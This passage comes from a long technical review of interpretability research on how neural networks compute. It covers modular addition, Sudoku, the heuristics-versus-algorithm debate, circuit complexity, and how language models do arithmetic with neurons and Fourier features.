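The extra factor makes the algorithm unreliable when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite each other. On a twelve-hour clock face, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. The network compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another. It got 32.8 per cent of sums right with a single circle, 91.4 per cent with three, and 100 per cent with all six. A bag of heuristics also adds up unreliable answers, but here the three main circles run the same procedure at different frequencies. The other three run a simpler variant, without the absolute values, that works best where the main ones fail.

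Many networks fit neither description. By a strict test, only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained, and 6 to 12 per cent of the deeper ones, arranged numbers in clean circles. Other networks arranged them in lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers did not analyse in detail. Still, *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in image-generating networks that add numbers shown as pictures.

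Researchers also disagree about whether the clock and the pizza are really different. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined one network of each kind that Zhong and colleagues had released. When they looked at all the MLP neurons that shared a frequency, they found the pizza's disc of midpoints in both networks. They concluded that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. However, Zhong and colleagues had found that the output score for the right answer depended strongly on $a-b$ in the pizza network and much less in the clock network.

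*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) describes a single algorithm at a more abstract level. It compares the networks to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the network outputs the candidate that fits all the sets best. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and experiments with many moduli confirmed this. At this level, clocks and pizzas are two ways of carrying out the same plan, so the number of algorithms depends partly on how detailed the description is.

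Modular multiplication shows that a compact algorithm can look messy. Earlier studies found that networks trained on it seemed to use all frequencies at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the researchers' choice of transform, which suits addition but not multiplication. With a suitable transform, a few frequencies stand out, showing that the network uses logarithms to turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for instance, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. So the failure to find a compact algorithm in a network such as OthelloGPT is only weak evidence that it has none.

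### Sudoku

Sudoku has more parts than modular addition, since a player must fill a nine-by-nine grid so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit once. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on 2.7 million puzzles. They followed the design of *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (2025), whose network solved 98.9 per cent of randomly generated boards. Each training example listed the clues and then the steps of a solving program, including guesses the program later took back. Their transformer solved 97.5 per cent of unseen puzzles.

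The network seems to derive the digits that could go in a cell from facts about the cell's row, column and box. At the point where the clues end, linear probes for the digit in each cell never got above about 80 per cent accuracy, which suggests that the network, unlike OthelloGPT, doesn't represent the grid cell by cell. Probes for facts such as "row 4 already contains a 7" were perfect in the middle layers for all 27 rows, columns and boxes. Probes for the digits that could still go in a cell were also perfect there. For any one digit, the directions of these probes were similar for cells that shared a row, column or box and nearly unrelated for cells that shared none.

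To test whether the network uses these facts, Kniazev and Fijalkow took 300 positions and the same positions one step later. They copied three facts from the later activations into the earlier ones: that the newly placed digit was present in its row, column and box. This should make the network's preferred placement look illegal. When they did this at layer 4, the logit of that placement fell by about 25, and the network's top choice changed in more than 99 per cent of cases. About a quarter of the new top choices were not valid placements on the original board, so the edit seems to have altered more than the three facts.

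Attention heads in the middle layers enforce the rules. Many of them concentrate on one box, or on a band of three rows or three columns. A head lowers the scores for placing a digit in a row, column or box it covers if the digit is already there, and raises them if the digit is absent. When Kniazev and Fijalkow ablated three of these heads, the logits of illegal placements rose by 0.94 to 1.69 in the region each head covers and fell slightly in a comparable region elsewhere.

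In the last layer, 91 neurons detect cells that have only one possible digit left. Each neuron responds to one cell, and every cell has one or two of them. A firing neuron raises the scores of all nine digits in its cell about equally, so the correct digit stays ahead if it was ahead already, as it was in 98.8 per cent of cases. On boards where two cells each had one possible digit left, ablating the neurons for the cell that the network was about to fill reduced the probability of that placement by 0.59 and did not lower the score of the other placement.

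Kniazev and Fijalkow describe this as an end-to-end account, but it covers only the easiest kind of step, filling a cell that has one remaining option. It does not explain how the network finds a digit that fits in only one place in a row, or how it guesses. The solving program always fills cells with one remaining option first, so the network saw direct demonstrations of this step. The separate neurons for separate cells also closely resemble the pattern neurons in OthelloGPT. The network appears to combine a shared model of the constraints with exact local rules that read from it.

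The representation also does not clearly meet the "learned" condition, because at the end of the clues, whether row 4 contains a 7 is a simple linear function of the input. It depends only on whether one of nine possible clues is in the list. The network's contribution is to organise this information by row, column and box, and to use it in that form.

### Small, closed worlds

Networks trained on Othello, modular addition and Sudoku represent each task in a form closer to its rules than to the way people write it down. They encode Othello colours relative to the player, numbers in modular addition as angles, and the Sudoku grid as a set of constraints. Researchers who expected the human format missed this structure or saw only part of it. These representations support the unified view, because a network that had learned only a collection of surface patterns would be unlikely to reorganise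 its input in this way.

The tasks also have exact rules and training data without mistakes, and the networks have nothing else to learn. These conditions let researchers check an explanation thoroughly, but they limit what the results show about language models. Nanda and colleagues note that their analysis took a lot of manual work on one task that a single circuit can solve, while larger models use more and larger circuits for much harder tasks. Researchers disagree about whether the periodic number features in pretrained language models, or the routes that transformers produce through Manhattan, reflect anything as coherent as what these networks learn.

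Li, Viégas and Wattenberg doubt that anyone will ever find a complete world model in ChatGPT. They expect general-purpose systems to have at most local world models, which explain the output only for some kinds of input. A language model could then have a coherent model of one domain and rely on loose heuristics in another, so researchers who found either in one domain could infer little about the rest of the network.

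## The case that a world model is a well-organised set of heuristics

Some researchers expect mixtures like the one in the Sudoku network because they think "world model" and "bag of heuristics" describe the same computation at two levels of detail. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, an October 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, proposed a deliberately strong version of this view, called the heuristics hypothesis.

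The post defines a heuristic as a local, interpretable and simple function that a network learns from its training data, such as a Boolean test, an arithmetic step or a look-up. This definition is broader than the usual one because it includes rules that are always right. Each layer contains many heuristics, and later layers use the outputs of earlier ones. For example, a heuristic in an image network could raise the score for "dog" when earlier heuristics have detected dog ears and a dog snout. The network handles new inputs by combining heuristics in ways that did not occur in training.

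Under this hypothesis, a network could still search and plan, but it would do so with heuristics. In a board game, rules in the early layers could pick out a promising move, rules in the middle layers could find the likely reply, and rules in later layers could evaluate the resulting position. Together, these rules would carry out a short search, although each one only matches a pattern.

The author accepts that language models contain maps of the world, and guesses that a network may use between a thousand and a million heuristics on a single input. A "world model" would then be a summary of some of those heuristics. The summary is convenient when the world model is accurate, but a researcher has to look at the heuristics themselves to find out why it is wrong in some places. OthelloGPT fits this description well. Its board representation predicts its moves, but only the rule for A4 explains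 why some discs briefly have the wrong colour in the early layers.

### Objections to the hypothesis

The author acknowledges that the hypothesis's main weakness is that it is consistent with anything a network might do, because any computation can be broken down into heuristics if their number is unlimited. The author therefore puts more weight on a narrower claim, that people will be able to understand the heuristics and how they work together.

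A commenter replied that this does not follow, because logic gates are easy to understand but a computer built from them is almost impossible to understand gate by gate. The author answered that automated tools would help and that researchers would rarely need to understand so many rules at once. That may be true, but it is a prediction about tools and does not follow from the hypothesis.

The same commenter suggested limits that would make the hypothesis testable, such as requiring each heuristic to depend on fewer than five heuristics below it and influence fewer than five above. Limits like these could rule out real cases, such as a single rule that detects six trapped discs in a line from a corner, which depends on eight squares. The author preferred to collect more evidence before adding limits.

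ricraz, in *ricraz's Shortform*, makes a similar complaint about shard theory, another attempt to explain networks in terms of smaller parts. Calling a network a set of heuristics mostly restates what many machine-learning researchers assume by default. ricraz finds it more useful to ask how heuristics combine into a hierarchy whose higher levels are increasingly directed at goals.

Another commenter cited evidence from shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 was especially good at decoding shifts of 13, by far the most common in its training data, which suggests a heuristic for that case. But it also decoded small shifts better than large ones, as would a procedure that moves one letter at a time and sometimes makes a mistake. The author replied that heuristics such as "b becomes a" and "c becomes b" would produce the same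 results if the network could chain only a limited number of them. The author also conceded that such a chain might count as an algorithm, so the two agreed on the likely mechanism and differed mainly over what to call it.

### An exact algorithm made of separate rules

A stronger argument, made in a reply to the 2024 report on OthelloGPT, is that a transformer running an exact algorithm could look like a mass of unrelated rules. Suppose a programmer writes a loop that checks for legal moves. The processor carries out a long series of local checks, and someone without the source code could recognise the loop only from their order. On parallel hardware the checks happen at the same time, so there is no order to go by. The reply gives binary addition as an example of an algorithm that could look this way.

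The school method works from right to left, and each column waits for the carry from the column before. Katz (2011), in *Notes on Complexity Theory*, shows how to compute all the carries at once. Number the positions from the right, and let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the digits in position $i$. The carry into position $i+1$ is

$$c_{i+1} = \bigvee_{k=1}^{i} (a_k \wedge b_k) \wedge (a_{k+1} \vee b_{k+1}) \wedge \dots \wedge (a_i \vee b_i)$$

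where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". In words, a carry arrives if both numbers have a 1 in some earlier position and at least one of them has a 1 in every position in between. Take 6 + 3, or 0110 + 0011. Three rules can produce a carry into position 4:

| Rule | Does it apply to 6 + 3? |
| --- | --- |
| Both numbers have a 1 in position 3 | No |
| Both have a 1 in position 2, and at least one has a 1 in position 3 | Yes |
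| Both have a 1 in position 1, and at least one has a 1 in position 2 and in position 3 | No |

Position 4 therefore receives a carry. The same method gives a carry into position 3 and none into positions 2 or 5. Each digit of the answer is 1 if its column, including any carry, contains an odd number of ones, so the result is 1001, or 9. Katz notes that modern hardware uses variants of this circuit.

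A four-digit adder has ten carry rules, and a 64-digit adder has 2,080. Each rule resembles a board pattern in Othello, where a run of squares meets one condition and the square at the end meets another. Removing a rule also has a limited effect, as one would expect with a heuristic. There are 256 pairs of four-digit binary numbers, including those with leading zeros. The second rule in the table applies to 48 of these pairs, but for half of the 48 another rule produces the same carry, so the adder would still get 232 of the 256 sums right without it.

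An exact algorithm can therefore consist of local rules with small individual effects. The pattern neurons are also nearly exact, so they are much weaker evidence against such an algorithm. The A4 rule is different because it sometimes gives the wrong answer, whereas every rule in the adder is correct. According to the reply, more complicated circuits may contain false branches that other parts have to suppress. A fallible rule could then belong to an exact algorithm, but only if later layers always correct its mistakes.

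### When a set of rules counts as an algorithm

If any computation can look like separate rules, researchers need another way to recognise an algorithm. The reply used one from complexity theory. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a four-digit adder cannot add five-digit numbers. Theorists therefore study families of circuits, with one circuit for each input length.

Bun (2023), in *Lecture Notes 12*, explains why an arbitrary family of circuits is not an algorithm. For example, the circuit for length $n$ could store whether the $n$th computer program ever stops running. Each circuit is trivial, since it stores only one answer. But no program can generate the whole family, because no program can determine whether every program stops.

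A family of circuits is uniform if one program can produce the circuit for any input length. In the standard version, the program may use only memory proportional to $\log n$. Katz describes the program as computing the number of gates in the circuit, the type of gate $i$, and whether a wire runs from gate $i$ to gate $j$. The carry formula is enough to determine all three for adders of any length. Bun also gives a theorem that a problem has such a uniform family exactly when an ordinary program can solve it in polynomial time. On this view, a set of rules amounts to an algorithm if a short description generates all of them, even if the network never represents that description.

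The proposal needs some revision before it can apply to trained networks. The 1,036 patterns in Othello pass its test of having a short generator because the legality rule generates them. Any complete and correct list of patterns would also pass, because the regularity comes from the game. Even a look-up table of sums would pass, since a short program can print it. Excluding tables also requires a limit on the number of rules, which the formal definitions impose by requiring circuits of polynomial size. To add two ten-digit binary numbers, a table needs 1,048,576 entries, while the adder needs 55 carry rules.

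A second difficulty is that OthelloGPT is a single circuit for one board size, so its list of rules is finite. A program can generate any finite list by storing it and printing it. The relevant measure for a single network is therefore how much shorter the program is than the list.

### What description length measures

The usual measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object or computes a function. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, tried to build a version for transformers. A real network never follows a neat set of rules perfectly, so they used a two-part code, which charges for the model and for its errors:

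$$L = -\log_2 \alpha(h) - \log_2 p(Y \mid X; h)$$

Here $h$ is a hypothesis, such as a setting of the weights, and $\alpha(h)$ is the prior probability the code assigns it. The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis. The second is the number of bits needed to specify the correct outputs $Y$ for the inputs $X$, given the model's predictions. If we applied the same idea to the rules inside a network, we would count the bits needed to describe a short generator and a list of exceptions. Algorithms and bags of heuristics would then be two ends of a scale, with most networks probably somewhere between them.

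A network's position on that scale depends on the language used to describe it. A few lines can generate all the Othello patterns if the language has a command for "every square in this direction", but if it only has names for the squares, the program must first state which squares are neighbours. The same problem arose in practice with modular multiplication, where the algorithm looked messy until a researcher described it in terms of logarithms.

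The invariance theorem states that changing the general-purpose language used to measure complexity changes the result by at most a constant, because a program in one language will run in another if one adds an interpreter. But Shaw and colleagues stress that such constants become negligible only for sufficiently complex data. The rules of Othello are so short that the interpreter could be longer than the difference a researcher wants to measure. Kolmogorov complexity also can't be computed in general, so although finding a short program that generates a set of rules proves that the rules are simple, failing to find one doesn't prove that they are complicated.

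Deleting rules at random from an adder usually leaves a set with no short generator. Suppose a coin toss decides whether to keep each of the 2,080 carry rules of a 64-digit adder. The remaining rules still get some sums right, and each is as simple as before, but describing the set usually requires recording nearly all the tosses. There are $2^{2080}$ possible sets and fewer than $2^{2070}$ programs shorter than 2,070 bits, so fewer than one set in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the full list of tosses. In OthelloGPT, the equivalent would be a rule for A4 with no counterpart on similar squares, and rules whose strength varied from square to square for reasons unrelated to the game.

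Training does not necessarily favour compact solutions. *Deep learning as program synthesis* defends the hypothesis that deep learning does something like a tractable search for programs. Shaw and colleagues hand-built a transformer that had a short description, solved an algorithmic task and generalised well. It scored highly on their training objective, but standard optimisers starting from random weights did not find such solutions. In modular addition, ordinary training with weight decay did find a compact algorithm, so whether training finds one seems to depend on the task and the training method.

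### Three meanings of "coherent"

Much of the disagreement arises because people use "coherent" to mean three different things about a set of rules: that the rules share components, that their outputs agree with one another, or that they still work on new cases. A network's rules can have one of these properties without the others.

Sharing means that several rules use the same intermediate result. Bun's example is parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. A circuit can find the parity of each half and then combine the two, using each half's result twice. If the circuit can reuse results, doubling the number of bits roughly doubles its size. Without reuse, it needs two copies of the circuit for each half, so its size roughly quadruples. Both versions always give the same answers, so detecting sharing requires looking inside the network. OthelloGPT's rules share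 results to a large extent because they use the same board.

Consistency describes a network's outputs. The version of OthelloGPT trained on championship games was inconsistent when it accepted different moves in the same position. Outputs can be consistent even if the computations behind them share no components. For example, an adder with a separate copy of every gate for each digit of the answer still produces digits that always agree.

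The four-digit adder also shows that a system can be consistent and exact without extending to longer numbers. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) found in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* that whether a trained network extends to longer inputs can depend on its random starting weights. They trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of a fixed length, usually 16 different whole numbers, and the networks learned to sort random lists of that length perfectly. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, some networks still sorted perfectly, while others got almost every list wrong.

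Only the networks that needed both attention layers also sorted much longer lists almost perfectly. The one-layer method failed even at the training length if the list was a shuffled run of consecutive numbers. Numbers this close together are rare in short random lists, so training hardly penalised the fault, but they are common in longer ones.

The better method works much as the heuristics hypothesis predicts. At typical spacings, the first attention layer focuses on the correct next number about 86 per cent of the time, and the second does so about 99.5 per cent of the time. Gatmiry and colleagues think the first layer supplies a rough upper limit for the next number, which lets the second search a narrow range. If they are right, an early step that is sometimes wrong helps produce a sorting method that works far beyond the training data.

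The uniformity criterion also fails to distinguish between these two kinds of network, although only one still sorts correctly as lists get longer. Both are transformers that apply the same weights at every position and have no positional encoding. Both therefore count as uniform, because a short program that contains the weights can generate the circuit for a list of any length.

Using fewer parts did not reliably help either. When Gatmiry and colleagues trained networks to find the smallest number in a list, the pattern reversed, and the networks that needed only one attention layer did better on longer lists. This is evidence against measuring simplicity by the number of layers a network uses, but not against measuring it by description length. "Sort any list" is a shorter description than "sort any list unless its numbers are too close together", although sorting any list took more layers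 in these experiments.

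## Does a language model add numbers with many separate rules?

Unlike a network trained only to sort lists or play Othello, a language model picks up arithmetic while learning to predict text, so it could end up with a table of memorised sums, something like column addition, or neither. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models use a bag of heuristics, in which many neurons each recognise some numerical pattern and slightly raise the scores of the answers that fit it.

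They studied four models with no extra training on arithmetic. Each prompt had four tokens, such as "226", "−", "68" and "=", and the answer was a fifth. This was possible because the models have a single token for every whole number up to a limit (1,000 in the Llama models, 520 in the other two). The model therefore has to produce all the digits of the answer at once. In most experiments the two numbers ranged from 0 to 300, and division ignored remainders, so 45 ÷ 4 is 11. The models differ greatly in how often they are right:

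| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

The division scores of Pythia and GPT-J look better than they are, because half of the division prompts have the answer 0.

### Finding the neurons that matter

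To locate the circuit for arithmetic, Nikankin and colleagues ran prompts that the model answers correctly and patched one component at a time. For example, they replaced the output of one MLP layer during "226 − 68 =" with its output during "21 + 17 =". They scored the effect as

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right) - 1$$

where $r$ is the right answer to the first prompt (158), $r'$ is the right answer to the second (38), and $P$ and $P^*$ are the probabilities before and after the patch. The score is high if the patch makes 38 more likely or 158 less likely.

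In Llama3-8B, few attention heads had much effect on the answer. Three of them matter for all four operations, and they copy the first number, the operator and the second number to the position of the equals sign. MLP layers in the second half of the network then process this information. A linear probe could pick out the right answer only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 onwards. The first MLP layer also matters, because its neurons add facts about each number separately. One neuron fires for numbers near 17 or 170, and another for numbers that end in 8.

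To test whether this circuit is enough, they replaced everything outside it with its average output over all arithmetic prompts. They measured faithfulness by

$$F = \frac{NL(\text{circuit})-NL(\text{nothing})}{NL(\text{model})-NL(\text{nothing})}$$

where $NL$ is the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit, and "nothing" means that every component is at its average. The circuit scored 0.96 on average across the four operations. This doesn't mean that it gets 96 per cent of sums right. If the right answer has a logit of 24 and a wrong one has 25, $NL$ is still 0.96.

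Patching single neurons showed that most of the effect comes from a few of them. Faithfulness stayed high when only the 200 most important neurons in each of the later layers, about 1.5 per cent of the layer, were left intact and the others were fixed at their average output. Those averages may be enough to make the network predict a number, so the result means that about 200 neurons per layer carry most of the information that distinguishes one sum from another. The important neurons differ between operations, but the sets for two operations overlap by 54 per cent on average.

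### Matching neurons to rules

Nikankin and colleagues plotted each important neuron's activation for every pair of numbers and saw patterns that a person can name. Neuron 12439 of layer 24, for example, fires on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180. They sorted these patterns into five types:

| Type | When the neuron fires | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Range | A number lies in some interval | Answer between 150 and 180 |
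| Remainder | A number leaves a given remainder | First number leaves 2 when divided by 5 |
| Digit pattern | A number has certain digits in certain places | Answer ends in 64 |
| Identical operands | Both numbers are the same | In subtraction, raises the score of 0 |
| Several results | A division has one of a few answers | Answer is 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

The first three types can apply to either of the two numbers or to the answer. Neurons that respond to one of the two numbers seem to pass information to later layers and usually don't raise the scores of plausible answers, so the researchers call their rules indirect. Direct rules depend on both numbers and raise the scores of matching answers.

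A program then matched neurons to rules. For a rule satisfied by $k$ prompts, it listed the $k$ prompts that activated a neuron most strongly and assigned the rule to that neuron if at least 60 per cent of them satisfied it. For direct rules, it ranked prompts by the neuron's activation multiplied by the logit that the neuron's output vector gives to the right answer. A neuron could match several rules. In Llama3-8B, 91 per cent of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation (200 in each of 16 layers) matched at least one.

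The same match score is stronger evidence for some rules than for others. Half of all numbers are even, so a neuron unrelated to evenness would score about 50 per cent on "the first number is even" by chance. Only about a tenth of numbers end in 8, so a score of 60 per cent on "the first number ends in 8" is far above chance. The program could also try many rules, including 83 remainder rules for each of the two numbers and for the answer. The researchers chose the threshold by estimating false matches and misses by hand, because nobody knows the true labels. The 91 per cent figure is good evidence that most important neurons respond to recognisable patterns, but not that they follow their rules closely. But many of OthelloGPT's pattern neurons detect their patterns almost without error.

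The method for direct rules can also mislabel neurons. A neuron might fire equally on every subtraction and always raise the scores of 150 to 180. After the multiplication, its top prompts would be those with answers in that range, so it would get the label "answer between 150 and 180" even though its firing doesn't depend on the numbers in the prompt. The plots rule this out for neurons like 12439, but the overall percentage does not.

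Later studies found the labels less stable than the headline figure suggests. In *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) applied the same threshold to the 320 most important addition neurons in Llama3-8B, but tested only rules about single digits of the answer, and just 66 neurons matched. Leaving out rules about ranges and remainders must explain part of the difference. A linear classifier using all 320 neurons together identified each digit with more than 90 per cent accuracy, so many neurons that fail the threshold probably still carry information about digits.

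Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, 2026) gave Llama-3 models the same sums as bare expressions, Python code and word problems. Many of the same neurons mattered in all three formats. In Llama-3-8B, the rule types assigned to these shared neurons overlapped substantially between formats, but on average only 30.6 per cent of the neurons had exactly the same types in all three. If a neuron's label changes with the format of the sum, the label describes at most part of what the neuron does.

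### How weak votes pick out 158

Nikankin and colleagues use 226 − 68 as their running example. Several neurons fire on this prompt, and each adds a little to the logit of 158. A simplified version shows why that can be enough. Suppose there are only three rules, and each gives one point to every number that fits it:

| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Has 5 as its tens digit | Total |
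| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 258 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only 158 satisfies all three rules, though no single rule identifies it. In the real model, far more neurons contribute to the answer, with different strengths, so a few can respond incorrectly without changing it.

The networks that learned modular addition also added up weak votes, so this alone does not distinguish a bag of heuristics from an algorithm. The difference is in how the network produces the votes.

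The labels are weak evidence about whether the model uses many separate rules. To fire because the answer to 226 − 68 ends in 8, a neuron needs the result of subtracting 8 from 6 and borrowing. Indirect rules could provide it: one neuron detects that the first number ends in 6, another that the second ends in 8, and a third fires when both do. A hundred such combinations would cover every pair of last digits. A more general procedure could also provide the result, and the classification would look the same. For addition in Llama-3-8B, Naganna and colleagues found that about 79 per cent of the labels on shared neurons concern the answer. These labels identify which answers the neurons favour, but most of the arithmetic may already be done before those neurons fire.

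### Switching the rules off

Nikankin and colleagues tested the rules with two ablation experiments. In the first, they switched off all the neurons that matched one rule at a time and measured accuracy on 100 prompts that satisfy the rule and 100 that don't. For example, 226 − 68 satisfies the rule "the first number is even". Accuracy on prompts that satisfy the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent. For most rules, accuracy fell less on the other prompts.

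The researchers give two reasons why accuracy didn't fall further. Some neurons don't fire on many of the prompts that satisfy their rule, so switching them off makes no difference there. Each prompt also satisfies several unrelated rules, so other neurons still support the right answer. We would expect the second reason to hold for a bag of heuristics, but it is also compatible with other mechanisms, because backup components are common in language models.

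In the second experiment, the researchers listed the rules that a prompt's numbers and correct answer satisfy, then switched off the neurons that best matched those rules. In all four models, this reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons from rules that the prompt doesn't satisfy. The labels therefore let a researcher predict which neurons a particular sum depends on.

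This is the best evidence in the paper that the neurons matter, but it doesn't show that they do the calculation. Many of the rules concern the answer, so the experiment removes neurons that push towards 158, and the model then stops answering 158. A network that calculated 158 with an exact algorithm and used these neurons to output it would fail in the same way.

### Wrong answers

A bag of heuristics might fail because it has too few rules for some sums. Nikankin and colleagues tested this in Llama3-8B by comparing 50 prompts that the model gets right with 50 that it gets wrong. The wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons together added slightly less to the logit of the right answer. The researchers therefore attribute the errors to weak support for the right answer rather than a lack of rules.

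The difference and the sample were both small. The result is also close to a restatement of the problem, because a model won't give the right answer if that answer has too little support. A better test would check which rules misfired and whether they supported the wrong answer the model gave.

Results from Naganna and colleagues also suggest that missing rules are not the main problem. Llama-3-8B solved 75.4 per cent of 2,520 multiplications as bare expressions but 96.9 per cent as Python code. When it failed at a bare multiplication that it could do as code, copying in the activations of neurons shared by both formats from the successful run corrected the answer in 80 to 85 per cent of cases. The figure was above 97 per cent for addition and subtraction. They conclude that the failures come from how the same neurons are activated, not from separate circuits for each format. But they copied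 activations from layers that help produce the answer, so they may have transferred the finished answer. In that case, the result would not explain what went wrong earlier in the network.

### How the rules develop in training

Pythia's developers released copies of the model from many points in its training, which let Nikankin and colleagues look for an earlier mechanism that the heuristics might have replaced. They examined the model every 10,000 steps from step 23,000, when it first performed well at arithmetic, to the final step, 143,000. Some of the final model's neurons already followed their final rules at step 23,000, and more did as training went on. Other neurons followed rules that later disappeared, but these were less important. The rules that survived to the end accounted for 79 per cent of the heuristics' contribution on average.

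Nikankin and colleagues also repeated the second ablation experiment on each version. Removing 25 neurons per layer that matched a prompt's rules brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. On the paper's website, they say this makes another mechanism based on an algorithm "unlikely". They found no sudden switch like the one in grokking. In *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng and colleagues describe a similarly piecemeal process for multiplication, in which models first learn shortcuts that depend on few of the input tokens and later add more complicated ones.

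However, Pythia is a poor model for this purpose, because even at the end of training it gets only 30 per cent of additions and 4 per cent of subtractions right. Its training history shows how a model acquires unreliable arithmetic, but Llama3-8B, which gets 97 per cent of additions right, may have developed differently. As before, the ablations also don't distinguish neurons that calculate an answer from neurons that output it.

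### Separate rules or parts of a scheme?

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that people defined the rule types, so the network could divide up the task differently. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) suggest one alternative, that many of the heuristics are fragments of circuits that each handle one digit of the answer. For instance, a neuron for answers that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 responds only to the last digit, which must be 4 or 9. A neuron for answers between 200 and 290 responds mostly to the hundreds digit.

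To find such circuits, they looked for neurons whose activation depends on the pair of digits in one place, such as 7 and 1 in the units place of 347 + 231. They then replaced the activations of the units neurons with those from 261 + 512. The original sum is 578 and the other is 773, so the model should now answer 573, with only the units digit changed. In Llama3-8B, these swaps produced exactly the intended answer in 51 per cent of additions for the units, 33 per cent for the tens and 68.5 per cent for the hundreds. In Llama3-70B, the figures were 24, 15 and 33.5 per cent.

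The model therefore handles the digits partly separately, but these circuits are far larger than the 200 neurons per layer. In Llama3-8B, they include about 60 per cent of the MLP neurons in an average layer. The fragment hypothesis is also based on a small inspection by eye, and it doesn't fit every rule. Nikankin and colleagues describe one subtraction neuron that favours multiples of 8, and whether a number is a multiple of 8 can depend on all of its last three digits.

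Column addition also needs carries, and here the evidence for an algorithm is weak. Baeumel and colleagues replaced the units activations of 347 + 231 with those of 347 + 415, where the units add to 12. If the units circuit passed on the carry, the answer should become 582. Instead, the probability of 572, the answer without the carry, rose most. They think a separate mechanism handles carries. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, searched for a variable in two-digit addition that records whether there is a carry. The results were no better than chance in Gemma-2 and showed only faint signs of success in Llama-3.1. Neither study found a language model that carries the way column addition does, though a failed search can't prove that the variable is absent.

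Tokenization may be part of the reason. Column addition works on separate digits, while Llama 3 receives "226" as one token and has to produce "158" as another. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models with a token for each digit might work differently. Gemma 2 is such a model, so its first step produces only the 5 of 578. Baeumel and colleagues found that most of its later MLP neurons were sensitive to the hundreds digits at this step. A smaller group was sensitive to the tens digits, perhaps to check for a carry, and none were sensitive to the units digits. They didn't sort Gemma's neurons into heuristic types, so the experiment doesn't show whether single-digit tokens lead to fewer heuristics or just to heuristics about single digits.

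The overlap threshold also can't settle whether the model uses many separate rules. A neuron's activation could rise and fall like a wave as the answer increases, with a peak at every number that ends in 8. The prompts that activate it most would be exactly those whose answers end in 8, so the program would match it perfectly to that rule. Ten such neurons with peaks at different digits would get ten different labels, even though one formula describes them all.

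Du and colleagues found a sign of such a common scheme when they tried to force particular wrong answers. To change a final 6 into a 7, for example, they switched off the 50 most important neurons for 6 and set the 50 most important for 7 to their average activation on sums that end in 7. The model gave the intended digit 81.4 per cent of the time across all pairs of final digits, but the success rate varied by pair. A final 0 became a 1 in 98.6 per cent of cases and a 9 in 93.4 per cent, but a 4 in only 29.9 per cent and a 5 in 37.4 per cent. Ten unrelated rules would not explain why 0 is easier to change into 9 than into 4. The pattern makes sense if the network arranges the digits in a circle, where 9 is next to 0.

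## Do periodic number features amount to one addition algorithm?

If Llama arranges digits in a circle, it could add numbers by adding their angles, as small networks do in modular addition. Researchers call a number's angle on a circle with a given period a Fourier feature. On a circle with period 10, 8 and 108 share a point because they end in the same digit. A circle with period 2 shows only whether a number is even or odd. Ordinary sums don't wrap around, so a single circle with a short period can't give the answer, but several circles together can narrow it down to one number.

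### Rough size and exact remainder

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) further trained GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer language model, on sums of two numbers up to 260. The model then got 99.74 per cent of unseen sums right. Using the logit lens, they found that its best guess between layers 20 and 30 was usually wrong but often within 10 of the answer.

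They then converted the output of each layer into scores for all possible answers and split those scores into waves of different periods. On the prompt "Put together 15 and 93", the MLP of layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers, and attention layer 40 contributed mainly waves of periods 5 and 10. Waves with long periods raised the scores of numbers near the answer, 108. A long wave is almost flat around its peak, so it shows only roughly where the answer is. A wave of period 2 separates 108 from 107 but can't separate it from 106. The five strongest waves together were enough to pick out 108.

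To check that the model needs these waves, Zhou and colleagues filtered them out of the layers' outputs and measured accuracy again:

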